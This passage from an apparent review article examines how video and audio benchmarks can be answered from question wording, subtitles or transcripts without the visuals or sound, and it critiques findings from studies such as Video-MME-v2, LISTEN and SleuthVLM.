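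The boundaries between the four types are loose. For example, knowing that cooks pour oil into woks is also general knowledge. The last type, "imagined video", is doubtful because the researchers put every correct blind answer into one of the four types, and lucky guesses fit most naturally there. Their Video-MME example of this type asks why a man is angry, and the answer is that a woman called him "moonpie". A model is unlikely to imagine that detail by chance. A character in the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* objects to the nickname Moon Pie, so the model may have recognised the scene, or it may just have picked the oddest option.

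Rewriting the answer options would fix the wok and Spider-Man questions. The rope question is harder to fix because its video shows something ordinary, and most true statements about ordinary scenes are easy to guess.

### The same flaw in training data

Developers often train video models on questions like those in the benchmarks, rewarding each correct answer. Zhang and colleagues checked a popular training set, Video-R1-260K, which has about 116,000 questions on videos and 147,000 on images. GPT-5-mini answered 30.9% of them correctly from the text alone, so a model can earn some rewards in training without using the videos or images.

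The video questions seem easier than the image questions to answer without the visuals. In ten blind attempts, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 7.1% of the video questions right every time, but only 1.0% of the image questions. The researchers suspect that this is because video questions are expensive to write, so developers have language models write them. The question format may also matter. The model got only 33.4% of the image questions right at least once in ten attempts, whereas random guessing among four options would get 94%. Many of the image questions are therefore probably open-ended, which makes them harder to guess.

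To test whether the flaw does harm, the team removed every question that GPT-5-mini had answered blind and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 181,710. With 64 frames per video, the model's average score on the three benchmarks rose from 57.2% to 59.5%. Video-R1, which started from the same base model but trained on the full collection, scored 53.3%. It also did worse than the base model on the questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer blind (42.9% against 46.3%).

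Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to text shortcuts in the training data. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect. The figures for the full collection come from the published Video-R1 model, whose developers also prepared a separate dataset for an earlier stage of training, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. The filter also removes easy questions, and harder questions might train a model better for reasons unrelated to vision. Removing an equal number of questions at random instead, or easy questions that do need the video, would help settle this.

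### From a black screen to the full video

Another way to hide a video is to show a black screen. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) tested 20 models on 600 Video-MME questions, once with frames from the video and once with solid black frames. For the 16 models with downloadable weights, Lee added two intermediate conditions. One repeats a single frame for the length of the video, which shows a scene but no change. The other shows all the sampled frames in random order, which removes only the sequence.

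| Accuracy on 600 Video-MME questions | Black screen | One frame | Shuffled frames | Frames in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3% | 42.5% | 57.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7% | 48.2% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1% | 44.3% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| InternVL2-8B | 31.2% | 42.0% | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7% | 48.8% | 52.2% | 51.4% |
| Average of all 16 models | 35.8% | 42.8% | 53.1% | 55.4% |

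On average, the models kept about a third of their above-chance score when shown a black screen. One frame added 7 points, a variety of frames added another 10, and the correct order added only 2. Of the five models in the table, Qwen3-VL-8B had the best score with a black screen and the worst with the full video. Its score barely improved with more than one frame.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 47 more questions correctly with the frames in order than with the same frames shuffled, so Lee's conclusion that no current model uses frame order is too strong. The conclusion fairly describes most of the other models in this experiment, where they saw one frame every four seconds and at most 32 per video. In an hour-long video, neighbouring frames are then almost two minutes apart, and a model can often work out their order from their content or answer without it. Lee also tried up to 24 frames a second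 on 100 questions about time, and accuracy did not consistently rise, but Lee ran the shuffled test only with the sparse frames.

InternVL2.5-78B's results look like a fault in the setup. It scored 45.2% on a black screen, 44.8% with one frame, and 45.2% with all the frames, whether shuffled or in order. Lee ran the largest models in a compressed form to save memory and warns that compression may have damaged their vision. Because the score barely changed with the input, the model probably wasn't receiving usable images at all. An evaluator who had run only the full test could not have noticed this.

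### How much of the gap is real

The black screen may also have made some blind scores too low. On Video-MME questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 23.7%, which is below chance, with Lee's black screen and 38.7% when Zhang and colleagues left the video out. The two studies used different selections of questions, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap, because three Qwen2.5-VL models scored only 4 to 7 points lower in Lee's runs. Gemini may have commented on the black screen instead of choosing an option. Lee's setup cut off its replies after 16 tokens (words or pieces of words), so an answer after such a comment would have been lost.

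The choice of blind score matters because Lee measures input gain, the full score minus the blind score. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a full score of 55.2% and a gain of 31.5 points, the second-highest of the 20 models. With the other blind score, its gain would be 16.5 points, in the bottom half.

Lee also sorts the Video-MME questions by whether models answered them correctly with the video and with a black screen. Models were right on about 31% of the questions only with the video, 30% both times, 6% to 7% only with the black screen, and 32% neither time. Lee writes in the discussion that models can answer 70% of the questions regardless of the video, but that total includes the questions they got wrong both times. They answered only about 37% correctly with a black screen, and some of those answers were lucky.

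### Which video questions need the video

A benchmark-wide average hides large differences between question types. Lee ran three models on nine question types from MVBench, a test that uses short video clips, with about 50 questions of each type. The table gives the score on a black screen followed by the score with the video.

| Black screen / video | Qwen2-VL-7B | LLaVA-Video-7B | InternVL2-8B |
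|---|---|---|---|
| Scene transition | 62% / 96% | 86% / 94% | 66% / 98% |
| Unexpected action | 76% / 70% | 86% / 86% | 62% / 76% |
| State change | 34% / 50% | 28% / 56% | 54% / 58% |
| Action prediction | 24% / 64% | 20% / 64% | 38% / 68% |

On the questions about unexpected actions, two of the three models did no better with the video than with a black screen. Someone who saw only their scores with the video, 70% and 86%, would have thought the models were recognizing these actions by sight. Action prediction seems to be a much better test of seeing, because two of the models scored close to chance with a black screen and all three gained at least 30 points from the video.

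LLaVA-Video-7B got 86% of the scene-transition questions right on a black screen. According to the paper's main text, the correct answers are spread over four letters, so a preference for one letter can't explain the score. Lee argues that the questions give the answer away by naming the change they ask about, whereas state-change questions require the model to observe the change. However, the paper's supplement describes the scene-transition questions as having two options, with "yes" the more common answer. With two options, the other two models' scores of 62% and 66% on 50 questions could be luck. The 86% would be high in either case, but LLaVA-Video-7B was at least 20 points ahead of the others on the same wording, which suggests that something particular to that model contributed, perhaps similar questions in its training data.

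On Video-MME, the three models gained most from the video, about 40 points, on questions about visible attributes such as an object's colour. They gained less on questions that involve reasoning about time.

The same three models had lower blind scores on EgoSchema, between 20.6% and 31.8%. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 20.6%, about the 20% expected by chance. Pollard and Wray found that a LLaVA-Video model scored 46% on 50 EgoSchema questions without the video, and the small sample alone can't explain so large a difference. The two studies hid the video in different ways. Their estimates of how much the video added are much closer, at 26 and 31 points.

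### What "with subtitles" means

Evaluators often report two scores for a video benchmark, one with subtitles and one without. Both versions include the question, the answer options and the same video frames, and the version with subtitles adds the dialogue as text.

The model sees the frames both with and without subtitles, so neither score is a blind baseline. Without subtitles, it can still use the wording of the question and any answer options, and it can read any subtitles that appear in the frames. To measure what the dialogue contributes on its own, evaluators need another run in which the model gets the transcript and no frames.

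Dong, Li and colleagues ran this test on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, in *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026). On the 2,232 of Video-MME's 2,700 questions that have subtitles available, the model scored as follows.

| What Qwen3-VL-4B received, besides the question and options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 16 frames at full resolution | 56.18% |
| Transcript, no frames | 61.56% |
| 256 frames at a quarter of the resolution | 63.13% |
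| 256 frames and subtitles | 73.12% |

The transcript alone helped more than 16 sharp frames and nearly as much as 256 blurry ones. The median transcript takes up 1,539 tokens, compared with about 5,760 for the frames, although one in ten transcripts exceeds the frames' entire token allowance.

The model scored similarly when reading and when watching, but it must have got some different questions right each time, because adding subtitles to the frames raised the score by 10 points. The transcript must contain some answers that the model didn't find in the frames, and other answers must be shown without being spoken.

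### Subtitles can hide better vision

Dong and colleagues ran these tests to measure the effect of their method for choosing frames. It gives the model 128 low-resolution frames from across the whole video, plus 8 sharp frames chosen to be relevant to the question and different from one another. On the questions with subtitles available, but without giving the model the subtitles, the method scored 65.28%, against 63.13% for the 256 low-resolution frames. A gap of 2.15 points would arise by chance about once in a hundred tries.

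With subtitles added, the new method no longer had an advantage. It scored 72.13% and the old one 73.12%, a difference small enough to be noise. Subtitles raised the old method's score by 10.0 points and the new one's by only 6.9.

Suppose, for example, that a cooking video shows a label reading "smoked paprika" while the cook says, "Now the smoked paprika." Without subtitles, the model can read the label only in the new method's sharper frames, so the new method gets the question right and the old one doesn't. With subtitles, both get it right, and the score no longer reflects the sharper frames. Dong and colleagues suggest the same explanation and leave subtitles out of their main results for this reason. They don't report a question-by-question comparison, which would show whether the questions answered correctly only with the new frames are the ones that subtitles also answer.

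The problem extends beyond research on frame selection. A developer who improves a model's vision and tests it only with subtitles could wrongly conclude that the work achieved nothing. If only the language model improves, the "with subtitles" score might still rise, and the developer might announce progress in video understanding.

### Video-MME-v2

*Video-MME-v2* (2026), the successor to Video-MME, is designed to prevent text shortcuts. It has 800 videos with four questions each. Every question has eight options, so random guessing scores 12.5%, and at least one wrong option is plausible to someone who has caught only part of the evidence. The designers also ran Gemini 3 Pro on the text alone, removed the questions it could answer, and repeated the check after every revision. This kind of filter catches questions that can be answered from their wording, but it won't catch a question whose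 answer someone in the video says aloud unless the filtering model also gets the transcript.

The benchmark calculates its main score from groups of questions. In some groups, the four questions test the same ability in different ways. A model with $n$ right answers out of four gets $(n/4)^2$ of the credit, so one right answer earns a sixteenth instead of a quarter. In the other groups, the questions are steps in an argument, and answers after the first mistake don't count. Isolated lucky guesses therefore add very little to the score. Random guessing on a group of the first kind would average about 4%.

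| With / without subtitles or sound | Extra input | Group score | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Sound | 90.7 / n/a | 94.9% / n/a |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Sound | 49.4 / 38.2 | 66.1% / 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (thinking mode, 512 frames) | Subtitles | 39.1 / 30.3 | 55.9% / 48.8% |
| MiMo-v2-Omni | Sound | 38.6 / 29.9 | 56.1% / 47.1% |
| GPT-5 | Subtitles | 37.0 / 26.4 | 55.6% / 44.7% |
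| Qwen3-VL-235B (instruct version) | Subtitles | 25.0 / 16.5 | 43.3% / 33.8% |

In the "with subtitles" column, models that can process sound get the raw audio, and the others get text. *Video-MME-v2* credits Gemini 3 Pro's 11-point gain to native audio, including information in the voice that subtitles leave out. But GPT-5 gained nearly as much from subtitles, and slightly more on plain accuracy (10.9 points against 9.3). The extra information in the voice may matter little on these questions, or Gemini may not use it well. Running Gemini 3 Pro with subtitles instead of audio would show how much of its gain came from the words.

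The benchmark's first level, called visual information aggregation, gained the most from the extra input. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64.0 to 43.2 on that level and from 50.0 to 45.4 on the second level, which covers events over time. The first level's drop was larger partly because it includes questions about whether the sound matches the picture, such as whether a tone of voice fits a mood, which a model can't answer from silent frames. The score of 64.0 therefore doesn't measure vision alone, despite the level's name.

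*Video-MME-v2* also reports that open models depend more on subtitles than commercial ones do, but this is true only when the loss is measured as a share of each model's score. GPT-5 lost 10.6 points without subtitles, more than either of the two open models in the table. Qwen3-VL-235B lost 8.5 points, but that was a third of its score.

### Reasoning with and without subtitles

Many models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. *Video-MME-v2* found that this mode helped more when models were given subtitles. For Qwen3.5-122B with 64 frames, it added 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 without. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it added 1.5 points with subtitles and lowered the score by 0.6 without them. The paper concludes that models rely too heavily on language when they reason.

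The explanation may be simpler. Before thinking mode was turned on, Qwen3.5-122B scored 12.5 without subtitles and 20.9 with them, and thinking mode raised both scores by nearly 30%. A model that reasons in words will also reason more easily about evidence that is already in words. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B fit the paper's interpretation better, although a loss of 0.6 points is small. KimiVL-16B lost 3.3 points both with and without subtitles, so missing dialogue can't explain its loss.

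### Summaries and data videos

Transcripts also dominate when models summarise videos. In Patel, Ozyildirim and colleagues (2026), *LVSum*, up to ten people watched each of 72 long videos, marked the important moments and rated them. Three models then did the same task from 96 frames, from a transcript with timestamps, or from both. The score is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings of how important each second of the video is. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The people agreed with one another at only 0.134, which is roughly the best score to expect from a model.

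| Agreement with human ratings (τ) | Frames | Transcript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.101 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.089 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.046 | 0.073 | 0.064 |

All three models did better with the transcript than with the frames. With the transcript alone, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly nine tenths of what they scored with both. Qwen3-VL-235B did worse with both than with the transcript alone. It also selected more than half of the video for its summary, despite a 15% limit. Patel and colleagues suspect that mixing frames and text made it lose track of the instructions.

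The comparison favours the transcript. The videos average 16 minutes, so 96 frames is about one every ten seconds, while the transcript is complete. Nearly all the videos contain speech, and many are lectures, podcasts or news reports, in which the important moments are mostly things people say. Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced the transcripts from the videos' audio, so the test models had indirect access to the sound.

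Subtitles help less when the information is in charts. In *DATAVISTA*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,775 questions about 961 data videos, which explain statistics with animated charts and narration. They excluded videos whose main information came only through the narration. They then had Gemini 3 Flash answer the questions from the text alone and removed the ones it got right. Five other models, answering without seeing the video, scored 23 to 32 points higher on the removed questions than on the ones kept, so the filter was not just removing questions that Gemini had guessed correctly by luck.

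With 50 frames, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.2% without subtitles and 71.7% with them. Subtitles raised GPT-5's score by 2.8 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 4.5. People scored 91.7% with the full video and sound. The gains were largest on questions that combine information from several charts or moments. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 50.2% to 60.7%, while it gained 4.2 points on reading individual charts and lost 0.6 on questions about the video's storytelling. This is probably because narrators state comparisons and causes that the charts only imply ("exports fell because the drought hit wheat"), so a model with subtitles can read a conclusion it would otherwise have to work out.

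### When the words are not enough

On the data videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro with subtitles still scores 20 points below people. On *Video-MME-v2*, the best model scores 49.4 with sound, and people score 90.7. If the dialogue contained most of the answers, models that read well should be much closer to people. Both tests removed questions that a model could answer from the wording, and many of the remaining questions are about things that nobody describes.

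*LVSum* includes a video of dark, atmospheric music. Its transcript contains no words, and its pictures hardly change. Annotators marked the quiet opening, the point where the drums speed up, the slower section and the fade-out. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from frames and the transcript, described a logo between two stone pillars and a golden symbol surrounded by smoke. Its summary was fluent and organised but left out every musical event.

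Dialogue can also mislead a model, because what a character says may be false. A model that reads "I'm fine" in the subtitles may miss the broken arm in the picture. *Video-MME-v2* has groups of questions about a character who fakes his death. To explain the trick, the model first has to spot the details that contradict the death, and the other characters' lines are likely to support the lie.

### Is reading the dialogue a fair way to understand a video?

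One could reply to these results that dialogue is a legitimate part of a video, for example when a test measures whether a model can follow a film's plot. The people who took the human versions of *Video-MME-v2* and *DATAVISTA* also had the sound. Someone who wants a lecture summarised won't care whether the system looked at the slides, and a transcript is often the sensible input for this purpose, as in the agents that replace a soundtrack with text.

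This is a good reason to include dialogue in the test, but it doesn't justify calling the result visual understanding. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 61.56% of the subtitled Video-MME questions correctly without being given any video frames, so a model that scores 62% with subtitles may not be using the frames at all.

Removing the subtitles doesn't produce a clean test of vision either. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the man in the "moonpie" question is angry about something a woman said, so a model given only silent frames has to guess, even if its vision is good. Scores without subtitles therefore include some questions that can't be answered from the frames and others that don't require watching the video.

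How much the frames add depends on whether the model also has the transcript, because the two share some information. Adding frames to the transcript raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score from 61.56% to 73.12%, about 12 points. Adding them to the question alone seems to help much more. Dong and colleagues gave the model only the question and options for the 468 Video-MME questions that have no subtitles, and it scored 30.56%. If it would have scored the same on the subtitled questions, the 256 frames added about 33 points when it had no transcript.

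The 33 points are evidence that the model can get answers from the pictures. The 12 points measure how much its score with subtitles depends on the pictures, so they are the relevant figure when a developer offers a score with subtitles as proof that a model watches videos.

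## Audio questions answered without listening

Models can exploit the wording and answer options of questions in hearing tests, as they can in image and video tests. Speech adds another problem, because software can transcribe it with few errors and the transcript is all a model needs to answer many questions about it. A hearing test can therefore have a low blind baseline and still be easy for a model that reads a transcript instead of listening.

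### What a transcript keeps and loses

A transcript keeps the words and their order. If the speech recogniser also records when each word starts and ends, the transcript keeps the timing, including pauses. It loses tone of voice, accent and most of what identifies the speaker, along with music and background noise. The system in *SleuthVLM* works from a transcript, and its prompt lists music, applause, laughter, other sounds and tone of voice as missing from the transcript.

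How much these losses matter depends on the question. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) sorts 92 tasks from six audio benchmarks by the information needed to answer them. The transcript is usually enough for 36 of them, which the paper calls lexical. Another 30 concern properties of the whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion or the number of people talking. Twelve concern patterns within it, such as which word the speaker stresses, and the remaining 14 are mixed.

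Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, puts the same idea in terms of mutual information. The "acoustic surplus" of a question is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $A$ is the audio, $T$ its transcript and $Y$ the right answer. In the vase clip, the surplus is about zero for the question of what the guest brought, and large for how the host feels if only the voice gives the feeling away.

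### Eight audio models with the audio removed

In April 2026, Foo and colleagues audited eight open audio models on MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro, three benchmarks that cover speech, music and other sounds. They ran each model with and without the audio, and also ran its text-only backbone.

| Average of eight models | MMAU | MMAR | MMAU-Pro (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With audio | 68.6% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
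| Without audio | 44.6% | 34.2% | 36.0% |
| Text-only backbone | 37.4% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| Chance level | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| Retention ratio | 65% | 61% | 72% |
| Corrected for chance | 45% | 29% | 42% |

After the correction for chance, less than half of each score remains without the audio, compared with most of it in the plain ratios. MMAU-Pro also no longer looks like the worst of the three.

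The averages hide big differences between models. On MMAU, DeSTA-2.5 has a plain ratio of 43% but a corrected ratio of only 8%, so it could do almost nothing without the audio. Audio-Flamingo-3 has a corrected ratio of 72%. The backbone it shares with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scores 45.5% on MMAU. Without audio, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scores 48.7% and Audio-Flamingo-3 scores 60.9%. On MMAR, though, Audio-Flamingo-3 does slightly worse without audio than its backbone. Being better at guessing in general would have helped it on both tests, so its training probably included something close to MMAU, either questions in the same style or the questions themselves.

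In one MMAU question, the model must identify the source of "the moo sound". If the writer had asked about the sound at the end of the clip instead, a model would have had to listen.

On MMAU, the average model answered 39.5% of the questions correctly both with and without the audio, and 29.1% only with it. It answered about 5% correctly only without the audio, which gives a rough estimate of how many of the 29.1% were lucky guesses. The benefit of audio also varied by subject. Removing it lowered accuracy by 27.7 points on MMAU's speech questions and 18.8 on its music questions, but by only 2.9 on MMAU-Pro's 1,047 questions about sounds. On MMAU-Pro's 625 open-ended questions, the models did slightly better without the audio (67.9% against 66.0%). A small language model graded those answers, and it may have given credit for sensible general answers from models that hadn't heard the audio.

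Foo and colleagues also cut each clip into two to five equal pieces and asked the question about each piece separately. They report that only 3.0% to 4.2% of the questions that needed audio required more than one piece. That figure is probably too low, because one right answer from any piece was enough, and five pieces give a model five chances to guess correctly.

The average score per fragment doesn't have this problem. With half the clip, accuracy on MMAU fell from 65.9% to 64.6% on music questions and from 67.2% to 57.5% on speech questions. Music accuracy probably fell less because a song's genre is usually the same in both halves, while the sentence that answers a speech question is in only one.

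Speech questions seem to depend on the audio most. But removing a recording removes both the words and the voice, so the audit can't show whether the models used anything besides the words.

### What the recording adds to its words

To separate the two, Peng and colleagues compared each recording with synthesised readings of its transcript, one in a female voice and one in a male voice, and measured how much better models did with the original. As a check, they gave models the transcript as text and measured how much the recording added. They tested 19 open models and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

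| | Lexical | Whole recording | Patterns within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models, accuracy | 76.9% | 46.7% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy | 90.2% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Open models, gain over the synthetic reading | about 0 | 9.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, gain over the synthetic reading | about 0 | 27.7 points | 26.4 points |

The check gave similar results. On the last two kinds of task, the open models gained 8.0 and 2.7 points, and Gemini gained 23.8 and 22.6. On lexical tasks, the real voice barely improved any model's score, so Gemini leads there because it processes text better. On the other tasks, Gemini uses the voice and the open models mostly don't.

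*GlobeAudio* (2026) found a larger drop in accuracy on its own questions, which use natural recordings in several languages. Replacing the audio with a transcript lowered Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy by 8.69 points on average. The paper attributes this to the transcript lacking the tone and rhythm of the speech. That is plausible, but a model trained mainly to answer questions about recordings could also be worse at using a transcript.

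A model can have a low gain even when the sound reaches it. Peng and colleagues trained probes on the internal states of Gemma-4 12B, and one probe correctly identified the higher-pitched of two stretches of speech 97.9% of the time. The model answered the same questions correctly 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers did help the probe by giving it the start and end of each stretch. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about speaking style. The audio encoders of all four models it examined represented the style strongly, but the models differed in how they used it later.

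Peng and colleagues then trained two of the models on about 104,000 more questions about how recordings sound. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score on patterns within the recording rose from 34.0% to 78.4%, slightly above Gemini's, while its lexical score changed by at most a point. The new questions used the formats of the benchmark tasks, so some of the improvement could be practice. Most of it must have come from using the sound, though, because practice with a format should also help with the synthetic readings, and the model's advantage from the real recording grew from 1.8 points to 38.9.

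### Speech models as transcribers

If a model uses only the words, it should behave like a cascade, in which one program transcribes the speech and a language model answers from the text. Billa compared speech models with cascades answer by answer, using the same language model in each pair because two different language models would disagree even when reading the same text.

Ultravox, an open speech model, matched its cascade most closely. On a test of sorting news stories into four topics, they had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, while random choices would match about a third of the time. In 81% of those shared errors the transcription was correct, so the mistake came from the language model.

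Billa used synthetic voices for the news test and the other tests for which a transcript should be enough, so the sound added little to the words. High agreement is therefore expected on these tests, even from a model that can hear tone well. The results on natural speech are more informative. In a test of recognising emotions in dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, a cascade scored 51.8%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 51.9%, and the three open speech models between 30.2% and 43.6%. The cascade used a newer language model than some of the speech models, so part of its lead over them has nothing to do with audio. On sarcasm, where tone should matter most, Gemini scored 68.1% and the same cascade 60.0%.

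Qwen2-Audio differed more from its cascade, and on sarcasm their agreement was close to zero. Its accuracy on these yes-or-no questions was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the low agreement doesn't show that it was using the voice successfully.

Billa also tried to show that speech models need an internal transcript, by erasing the information about text from the internal states of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Accuracy fell to almost zero on every task, while erasing the same number of random directions did much less damage. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that had lost only the words would still get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by guessing. A score near zero suggests that the erasure, which Billa applied while the models were writing their answers, stopped them from writing usable answers at all.

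### Emotion in the words and in the voice

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents LISTEN, a benchmark that uses four kinds of recording to test whether models recognise emotion from the words or from the voice.

- In the first, actors say emotionally neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in an angry, sad or happy voice.
- In the second, the words and voice express the same emotion.
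- In the third, they conflict, as in sarcasm.
- The fourth has no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs.

For the first three, models answer from the transcript, the recording, or both. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best average of the models tested.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Transcript | Recording | Both | Always giving the recordings' most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
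| Neutral words | 96.6% | 34.9% | 41.7% | 16.9% |
| Matching words | 38.8% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Conflicting words | 31.8% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 39.0% |
| No words | n/a | 15.7% | n/a | 32.6% |

When the model gets only a neutral transcript, the right answer is always "neutral". A model that always answered "neutral" would score 100%, so the 96.6% is not a sign of skill. The transcript column for conflicting words also has its own answer key, based on the emotion in the words, so it isn't directly comparable with the columns beside it.

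Chen and colleagues conclude that these models transcribe more than they listen. The matching condition supports this, since Gemini did as well with the transcript as with the recording. The neutral condition does too, since adding the transcript to the recording lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's score from 34.0% to 19.8%. The transcript contained nothing that the recording didn't, so the model must have given the neutral words more weight when they were also in writing.

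However, the neutral condition shows that the models pick up some information in the audio beyond the words. The sentences give no clue to the emotion, yet Gemini scored 34.9%, about twice what it would get by always choosing the most common emotion.

The results from the conflicting condition are harder to interpret. Gemini barely beat always giving the most common answer, and it labeled most of the sarcastic clips as either ridicule or frustration. The answer options also overlap, since a sarcastic speaker might reasonably be labeled as expressing anger, frustration or ridicule. On sounds without words, all five models that accept audio scored between 15.7% and 22.7%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

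These models are from 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gains in the study by Peng and colleagues suggest that the best current models use the voice much more, although that study covers many tasks besides emotion.

### Music questions without the music

Text shortcuts can work on music questions, even though a transcript of an instrumental is blank. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave MuChoMusic, a four-option test about music, to 11 language models that can't process audio. Eight scored above 50%, and the best scored 56.4%, or about 42% after the correction for guessing. OpenMU, a music model built on Llama 3 8B, scored lower with the music than Llama 3 8B did without it.

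One question asks which instrument starts the piece, and the options are synthesizer, "rueful tune", acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out the rueful tune because it isn't an instrument, reasoned that acoustic guitars often open songs, and chose correctly. The test's makers had deliberately included such off-topic options to learn what kinds of mistakes models make. Zang and colleagues also found questions that no listener could answer. Two had "Not specified in the description" as the correct answer, evidently because a language model had written them from a caption.

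Questions written by experts can still be partly answerable from text alone. For *HumMusQA* (Weck, Puentes and colleagues, 2026), three music theorists wrote 320 questions and answered each other's without knowing the intended answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash still scored 42.7% from the text alone, against 55.9% with the music. On the questions that need formal training, the music made almost no difference (50.0% without it and 50.5% with it), though there were only about 55 such questions.

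In one question, the listener hears "a very popular type of synthesizer sound" and has to identify it as supersaw, square, triangle or sine. The last three are basic waveforms and only supersaw is known as a popular sound, so the wording points to supersaw. An expert reviewer who has just heard the supersaw may not notice this clue because they don't need it.

A model can answer music questions from captions, much as it can answer speech questions from transcripts. In *Jamendo-MT-QA* (2026), a language model that read descriptions of two tracks scored 65.6% on questions comparing them. Given only the genre, speed and singer's gender, it scored 12.9%. Random guessing would score 34.3%, so the lower result probably includes many refusals. The two scores show that the questions require information about the music, which text can supply. They don't show that the questions require real music understanding,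 as the paper claims.

*Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) paired each question in MusicQA, a dataset of open-ended questions, with an unrelated recording. It found that scoring answers by their similarity to a reference text could not distinguish the models' abilities.

Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, built a test with more control over the wording. They wrote a true caption for each of 400 ten-second recordings, such as "a distorted guitar and a clean piano", then swapped the two adjectives to make a false caption with the same words. Other pairs swap which instrument plays the melody or which enters first. Random guessing scores 50%.

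Qwen2-Audio picked the true caption for timbre (the character of an instrument's sound) 68.2% of the time without the music and 63.9% with it. It could presumably guess from the text because distorted guitars are more common than distorted pianos.

The two runs used different tasks, so the lower score with the music may not mean that the sound made the model worse. Without the music, the model saw both captions and chose one. With it, the model saw one caption at a time and said whether it matched. The drop is about 12 of 280 caption pairs, which could be noise. The model's choices with the music had almost no relation to its choices without it (a kappa of 0.03), so on timbre it was not simply repeating its guesses from the text. Cheng and Lerch think that a small part of its timbre score comes from the audio.

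The evidence of a text shortcut is stronger for the other two properties. When Qwen2-Audio was given the music, it was right about the lead instrument in 86% of the pairs it had also got right from the captions alone, but in only 42% of those it had got wrong. For which instrument enters first, the figures were 92% and 38%. The researchers then made two versions of 300 tracks, each with a different instrument entering first, so that every caption was true of one version and false of the other. Common sense about music could not help on this test, and the model scored 53.7%. The edited tracks may have sounded unnatural, which could have lowered the score, but the result is consistent with the model having mostly guessed on the earlier questions.

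### A system that reads the soundtrack

SleuthVLM, from November 2026, takes the use of transcripts furthest. One program transcribes the speech in a video and records the time of every word. A vision-language model then examines the silent video and the transcript over many turns, looking at frames, zooming in and searching for words before answering. The model never receives the sound. Using Claude Opus 5.5 as this model, the system has the best average score on four benchmarks designed to require both sight and hearing.

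| | Daily-Omni | WorldSense | OmniVideoBench | LVOmniBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical video length | 30 or 60 s | 2.4 min | 6.4 min | 35 min | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the transcript | 84.4% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with sound | 84.0% | 69.6% | 65.2% | 70.7% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with sound | 85.1% | 68.5% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 70.1% |

Unlike the models with sound, the system reads a transcript and searches instead of taking in the video once. Its lead over Gemini is half a point or less on the two benchmarks with short videos and nearly five points on the other two, which suggests that searching contributes most to the lead.

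A run on LVOmniBench supports this. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 70.7% to 74.4% when *SleuthVLM* gave it the same tools and transcript, with the option of listening to short stretches of sound. That closes most of the gap to Opus, leaving 1.1 points, or about 11 questions. Searching doesn't help every model, though. The older Qwen3-Omni-30B scored 12 points lower on average with the tools than without.

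The transcript adds much more to the score than to the lead. With a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, removing the transcript lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 62.9% on Daily-Omni and from 60.2% to 43.6% on LVOmniBench. On LVOmniBench, the model without the transcript took 24.6 turns per question instead of 17.0 and looked at 15.1 images instead of 9.2, but it still couldn't find what people had said. Removing only the word timestamps lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on each benchmark.

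Measuring the effect of searching alone would require testing the same model with the same transcript but only one look at the video. The paper's nearest comparison is an earlier system that works this way and scored about 12 points lower on Daily-Omni and WorldSense. That system used an older vision-language model, so the 12-point gap probably overstates the benefit of searching.

The system can answer some questions about sounds. In one video, the speaker mentions a helicopter and then says "Hear that?" In another, a question asks what a boy did at a certain moment, and three of the four options are things he might have said. The transcript has no words for a minute and a half around that moment, so the model correctly chose the fourth option, that he whistled.

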